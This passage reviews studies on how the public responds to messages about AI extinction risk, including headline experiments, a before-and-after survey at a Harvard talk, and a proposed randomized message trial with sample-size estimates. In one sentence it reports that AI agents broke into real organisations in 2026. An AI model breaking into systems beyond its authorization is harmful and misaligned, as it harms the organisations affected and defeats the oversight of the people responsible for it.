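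The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raise belief in that risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that other dangers give people a better reason to act. A parent could become more afraid of extinction after reading about it and still be far more likely to sign a petition about chatbots that harm teenagers than one about extinction. Participants in the June 2024 experiment also considered extinction less likely than present harms, which would help explain why extinction came last.

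The method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that extinction fails to motivate people. Even if all 18 messages were highly motivating, one theme would still rank last. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme. Participants only said what would move them to act, and nobody checked whether they signed anything.

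Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, including the Seismic Foundation. Among several explanations for the weak result, they suggest that people avoid thinking about death and therefore reject messages about extinction, though they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured a rise in concern, which counts against the idea that people simply dismiss such messages. Both studies took place before AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026. Those break-ins may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

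### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A longer and more personal appeal might persuade people more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions from the audience and a moderator, who also raised counterarguments.

The 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event chose from seven probability ranges for human extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies faced little outside interference. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people didn't change their answer. Of the others, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

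The study had no control group because every participant had attended the talk. A proper comparison would have admitted a random selection of the people who wanted to come and asked the rest the same questions twice, an hour apart. Without a control group, it is unclear how much of the rise the arguments caused. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. Others may have changed their answer because they had thought about the question for longer.

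Forty members of the audience answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were less willing to answer again, the rise would look larger than it was. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of discussion can shift some people's stated views on the same evening, but it provides little evidence about the general public and none about consensus messages, because the event presented arguments instead.

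### How to test a message about AI risk

A good trial would first record people's guesses about a particular survey result, then randomly assign them to groups. One group could read that 47% of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 question gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. Another could read the same result stated the other way, that 53% gave it less than a 10% chance. A third could read about the full range of answers, and a control group could read about an unrelated subject.

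Everyone would then guess the share again and give their own estimate of the risk. They would also say how worried they were about AI's present harms, how much they trusted AI researchers, and which specific policies they supported. The researchers could also offer participants a small sum to keep or donate, since the climate studies found that people can change their opinions without changing how much they give. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

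The trial would have to be very large to detect a change in worry as small as the one in the 27-country test. It would need about 6,400 people per group, or more than 25,000 for four groups. Detecting a change in perceived agreement as large as the one in that test would take only about 70 people per group. These estimates use the rule of thumb that each group needs 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*.

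Such a trial could also vary who delivers the message. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment that did this with warnings about AI. It showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system, and measured their trust in science before and after. The dataset, released in June, includes the design but no findings. About 106 people saw a post from each source, so the experiment can probably detect only fairly large differences between any two sources.

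The hardest part may be writing a message that is both true and simple. "97% of climate scientists agree" is short and describes a finding that researchers have confirmed in several ways. A message using the 47% figure would have to explain who answered, what they were judging and why the cut-off is 10%.

It would also be hard to write a message about what worries experts most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts each chose their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks. Only 27% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts had preferences, but they were far from agreeing on one main danger.

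A message about priorities could say that 70% of respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This is easy to state and doesn't ask the public to treat a forecast as an established fact, but it might persuade few people. When Većkalov and colleagues added to their climate message that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, it had no further effect on worry or support for action. They suspect that even 88% was too low to be convincing.
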